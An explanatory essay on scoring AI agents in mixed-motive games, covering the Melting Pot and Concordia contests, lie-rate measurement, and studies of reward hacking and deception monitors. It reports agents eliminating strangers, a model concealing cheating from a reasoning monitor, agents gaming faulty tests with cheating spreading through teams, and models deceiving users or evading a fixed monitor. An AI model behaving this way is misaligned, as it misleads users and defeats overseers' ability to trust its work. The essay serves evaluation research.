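The main score in a 2023 contest didn't directly measure whether agents helped others. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked the entries only by the tested agents' average return in 51 unseen scenarios drawn from four games. They had chosen scenarios where an agent could do well while helping others, though it may also have been able to do well without helping.

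Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier result. Teams with high returns often left the strangers badly off. In one video, two tested agents eliminate the only stranger and then share its territory.

The winning entry was a set of hand-written rules. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began the territory game with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and treated any neighbour that didn't perform the sequence as an outsider to hunt down. The Southampton team had used the same trick in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament. Another leading team wanted its agents to identify themselves by changing colour, but mixed up the colour codes and did poorly in that game.

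The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between their own side and the strangers, and they had not planned for hand-written rules. They concluded that scoring with several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial play, and that ranking teams game by game would have prevented a team from winning by doing well in only a few games. A reanalysis of the entries, *Beyond the high score* (2025), found that high scorers also tended to do better in scenarios that did not require prosocial behaviour. Some of them therefore seem to have won through general competence rather than skill at cooperating.

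### The Concordia contest

The organisers' next contest used language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams that each built an agent around the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams could change the agent's memory, prompts and reasoning steps but not the model, so a team with more money couldn't use a better one.

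The agents played in five kinds of story, narrated by another language model:

- friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly
- fruit merchants haggle over prices
- workers decide whether to strike for higher wages
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games

The organisers held back 14 scenarios for the final evaluation. Agents received individual scores, but the organisers chose scenarios in which an agent had to find mutual gains to do well. They added a few uncooperative groups to catch agents that cooperate with anyone.

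The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Scores dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from a simple baseline called the "rational agent" in their skill at persuasion, and only five entries clearly beat that baseline. The lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so their agents had probably adapted to those stories. Gemma 2 is also far behind current models, and the contest is now more useful for studying scoring than for measuring what agents can do.

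The winner depended heavily on how the organisers combined the results. They mainly used Elo ratings, which rank agents by who did better, because randomised settings made the raw scores hard to compare. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, came fourth on Elo in the first round, but four other methods placed it anywhere from second to thirteenth on the same results.

The five top-rated agents and the baseline then played each other in a final. MegaMind, the first-round leader, finished last by Elo, below the baseline, though it ranked fourth under three voting methods. Its designers built it to pick a personality to counter each opponent, which may have worked better against the organisers' characters than against rival entries. Elo ratings are also noisy when agents are close in strength.

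Elo can also change what entrants think they are building. One entry, peace_agent, is described as manipulating other agents' reasoning "in a zero-sum competitive environment", which is true of the ranking but not of the stories.

### Three agents, four rankings

A small example isolates the effect of the measure from the noise. Three agents play ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each promises to cooperate as long as its partner does. The honest cooperator keeps this promise and otherwise copies its partner's last move. The exploiter always defects, and the pushover always cooperates. Each agent plays four partners: two honest cooperators, an exploiter and a pushover.

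Group welfare is both players' total score over the four matches. A player can guarantee itself 10 points in a match by always defecting, so the worst-case loss is how far below 10 the most hostile opponent could push the agent's score.

| Agent | Own points | Wins | Group welfare | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cooperator | 99 (1st) | 0 (tied 2nd) | 203 (2nd) | 1 (2nd) |
| Exploiter | 88 (3rd) | 3 (1st) | 116 (3rd) | 0 (1st) |
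| Pushover | 90 (2nd) | 0 (tied 2nd) | 230 (1st) | 10 (3rd) |

Each agent comes first on at least one measure. Winning a match only requires outscoring the opponent, so the exploiter can win the most matches with the fewest points, and tit for tat could win Axelrod's tournament on total points without winning a match. The pushover's high welfare score includes its match with the exploiter, in which the exploiter gets 50 points and the pushover gets none. Nash welfare, the measure used in Welfare Diplomacy, would score that match as zero.

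### Which partners, and how many of each?

If each agent plays only a copy of itself, the honest cooperator and the pushover both score 30, so self-play can show whether such agents cooperate with each other but not whether they can defend themselves. Welfare Diplomacy's peaceful GPT-4 agents did well in self-play but worse when the researchers added an attacker.

Testing with a mix of partners reveals the difference, but the result then depends on the mix. If a second pushover replaces one of the two honest partners in the example, the exploiter's total rises from 88 to 124 and the honest cooperator, still at 99, falls to second place, even though the agents being tested and the payoffs are the same. Reporting a separate result for each type of partner is safer, because readers can then calculate the average for whatever mix they expect to meet. Melting Pot allows this because its strangers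 include free riders, unconditional cooperators and players that retaliate after one, two or three defections.

Training results also look different when agents play with unfamiliar partners. In the first version of Melting Pot, agents trained on the group's reward often did worse with such partners than agents trained on their own reward. Agapiou and colleagues found the same overall, with exceptions such as Cleanup, where only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play.

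Agents from the same team can still recognise each other when a test mixes them with strangers. As a precaution, the test can include scenarios with a single tested agent, which has no teammate to recognise. It can also count the strangers' returns towards the score, so that hunting them down lowers it.

### Points or rank, and when to stop

Ranking agents by wins or Elo brings back the incentives of relative scoring, including the incentive to give up some points to hurt a rival. Smith and colleagues had a good reason for using Elo, since a score of 20 in one scenario might be harder to get than 40 in another. But they also rescaled each score between the lowest and highest possible in its scenario. Rescaling makes scenarios more comparable without making one entrant's result depend on another's, so it is the better choice when the designer knows those limits.

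An agent can gain by defecting in a known last round even if the evaluator counts points. A fourth agent that plays like the honest cooperator but always defects in round ten gets 105 points against the same four partners, more than any agent in the table. Its three wins equal the exploiter's. Group welfare falls only from 203 to 200, and the agent keeps its promise in 37 of 40 rounds. DeepMind's Learned Deviator did something similar in Diplomacy.

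If agents don't know which round is last, as in Axelrod's second tournament, they can't wait until retaliation is impossible and then betray their partner. Testing agents both with and without a known last round is more informative, because the difference between the results measures how much an agent's good conduct depends on the threat of retaliation. The evaluator should also record when each breach happened and what the agent gained from it. The Learned Deviator honoured 99.8% of its contracts, but that rate could describe an agent with a few harmless breaches or one with a single ruinous betrayal.

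### One total or several?

If an evaluator combines points and honesty into a single score, a large enough gain from a lie will outweigh the penalty for it. *PieArena* avoids this by reporting a model's share of the deal, lie rate and reputation separately.

Separate figures don't produce a winner. An evaluator who needs one can set a threshold for each measure and rank only the agents that pass. In the example, requiring a group welfare of at least 150 and a worst-case loss of no more than 5 would exclude the exploiter and the pushover. The last-round betrayer would still pass, with a group welfare of 200 and a worst-case loss of 1, so the test also needs a measure of honesty. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the evaluator should fix them before seeing the results.

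### Counting lies where lying could pay

A low rate of lying may only mean that an agent had few reasons to lie. For their tests of broken promises, Shi and colleagues therefore listed every possible combination of announcements in a game and calculated what each player could gain by breaking its own. If the others keep their word, the incentive to lie is

best payoff from any move − payoff from the announced move.

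In the prisoner's dilemma, this is 2 when both players have announced cooperation, and zero for a player who has announced defection.

They then compute a rate for each kind of lie, such as selfish lies:

selfish lies told / situations in which a selfish lie was possible.

Suppose two agents each face 100 situations, and lying benefits them in 25. The first agent lies in 20 of those 25 and nowhere else. The second also lies 20 times, but evenly across all 100 situations, so only 5 of its lies benefit it. Both agents lie 20% of the time overall, but in the situations where lying is beneficial, the first lies 80% of the time and the second 20%. The first agent is much more dangerous to a partner with something to lose, while the second may just be careless.

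The calculation assumes that everybody else keeps their word. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent may break a promise to volunteer because it expects someone else to step in. If nobody else has said they will volunteer, the method classes the broken promise as sabotage, although the agent may have hoped to gain. Shi and colleagues also ran each situation five times and kept only the most common answer. In a game with two moves, a model that lied in two runs out of five would count as completely honest. Reporting all five runs would avoid this.

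The method also needs a known payoff for every move, which is easy to provide in a matrix game but hard in a story like Concordia's, where a language model decides what happens. In such a story, a designer can at least write pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether a lie would help.

Changing one payoff, such as the multiplier in Public Goods, while keeping the story the same helps separate a model's habits from its response to incentives. For example, an evaluator could raise the temptation payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 2 to 6 in steps. If the rate of broken promises rises from 2% to 60%, the evaluator can't use the model's honesty at low stakes to predict its honesty at high stakes.

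### Can an agent game an honesty score?

An agent in these games could earn a perfect honesty score without being a good partner. It could always announce defection and then defect, make no promises, or make only promises that require no sacrifice to keep. Evaluators should therefore report honesty scores alongside the number and value of the promises made and what the agent's partners earned.

A bigger problem arises if developers train on the score. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. After extensive training with the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the model still cheated but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. An honesty test is more trustworthy if the developer hasn't trained on it, so some scenarios and measures need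 to stay secret.

Automated judges also make mistakes. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human judgements of deception on 93.3% of 480 samples. That is good enough to tell a model that deceives in 90% of cases from one that does so in 6%, but not to compare two mostly honest models. If the judge misclassifies 6.7% of honest messages and 6.7% of dishonest ones, it will flag 6.7% of the messages from an agent that never lies and 11% of those from an agent that lies 5% of the time. More than half of the second agent's flagged messages will be honest.

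If people label a sample by hand, the evaluator can correct for this. Let *f* be the share of honest messages that the judge flags and *m* the share of lies that it misses. The true rate is then

(flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*),

which gives (0.11 − 0.067)/(1 − 0.134), or 5%, in the example. The correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on every model. A fluent model may be harder to catch, so the labelled sample should include messages from each model tested. Where a promise names a specific move, a simple program can compare the two without a judge, as in Shi and colleagues' games.

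### What agents do with a score they can cheat

The agents described so far deceived each other, but agents can also cheat the evaluator. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade the only way to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The team instructions also described the scoring rule, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the difference to that sentence. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that didn't receive it.

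The cheating then spread. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. The record may have both suggested that cheating was allowed and shown agents how to do it, because it contained code that passed a test no correct answer could pass.

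An early warning from an honest agent worked better. In one experiment where agents could see a single cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks. The comparisons are still strong evidence, because many of them changed only a label or a sentence. They also show that testing an agent alone can miss behavior that appears once the agent sees how others' work was graded.

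*DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 Gemini agents worked on mathematical proofs. Some exploited a flaw in the grader, while about a quarter of the group audited the results, refused to take part or filed complaints. Nobody had planned either response. A score that counted only accepted proofs would have rewarded the agents that cheated and given nothing to those that reported them, so evaluators who want faults reported have to give credit for reporting them.

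### A monitor that keeps learning

Li and colleagues trace this kind of cheating to what the evaluator can see. If the evaluator sees only the final result, an agent can gain by hiding how it got there. They add two other models to the training. A monitor reads the agent's whole record and either accuses it of a specific deception, with quoted evidence, or clears it. A verifier then checks the monitor's report. If *r* is the agent's ordinary reward and *V* the verifier's score for a proven accusation, the agent trains on

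*r* − *λV*,

where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The monitor trains on *V*, so it learns to find new tricks as the agent invents them.

A correct report should score at least *c* points more than a wrong one, so an imperfect verifier will still score the correct report higher on average if the verifier's average error is always below *c*/2. Li and colleagues prove that, under this condition and with large enough penalties, honest behaviour is the only equilibrium outcome. In their tests, the estimated error ranged from 0.18*c* to 0.49*c*, so the least accurate verifier was just below the limit.

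They tried the method on three small models. In one task, the model plays a professional who has made a mistake or has a hidden motive, and a user asks about it. The table shows how often the models deceived the user, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Before training | Trained on task reward | With a fixed monitor | With a learning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 93% | 87% | 6% |
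| Qwen3-4B | 81% | 77% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 31% | 80% | 7% |

Under the fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply as the agents found wording that the monitor didn't detect. The honest agents also had lower ordinary task scores than agents trained on that score alone, because the automated grader gave lower marks for admitting a mistake than for covering it up. An evaluator using only that score would have picked the more deceptive agents.

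In a second task, models answering questions could consult a forbidden source of correct answers. When trained on results alone, they used it almost every time. The learning monitor cut this to about zero. Much of this success depended on a simple check that the evidence quoted by the monitor appeared in the record. Without this check, the verifier accepted about half of the invalid accusations, and the agents went back to using the forbidden source.

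Li and colleagues tested this remedy on a narrower problem than deception in mixed-motive games. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, the results in the first task varied widely, and each agent worked alone. A negotiator or a Diplomacy player deceives other players, who can't read its private record. The evaluator of a simulated game can read that record, so a learning monitor could compare an agent's plans with its promises, but Li and colleagues did not try this.
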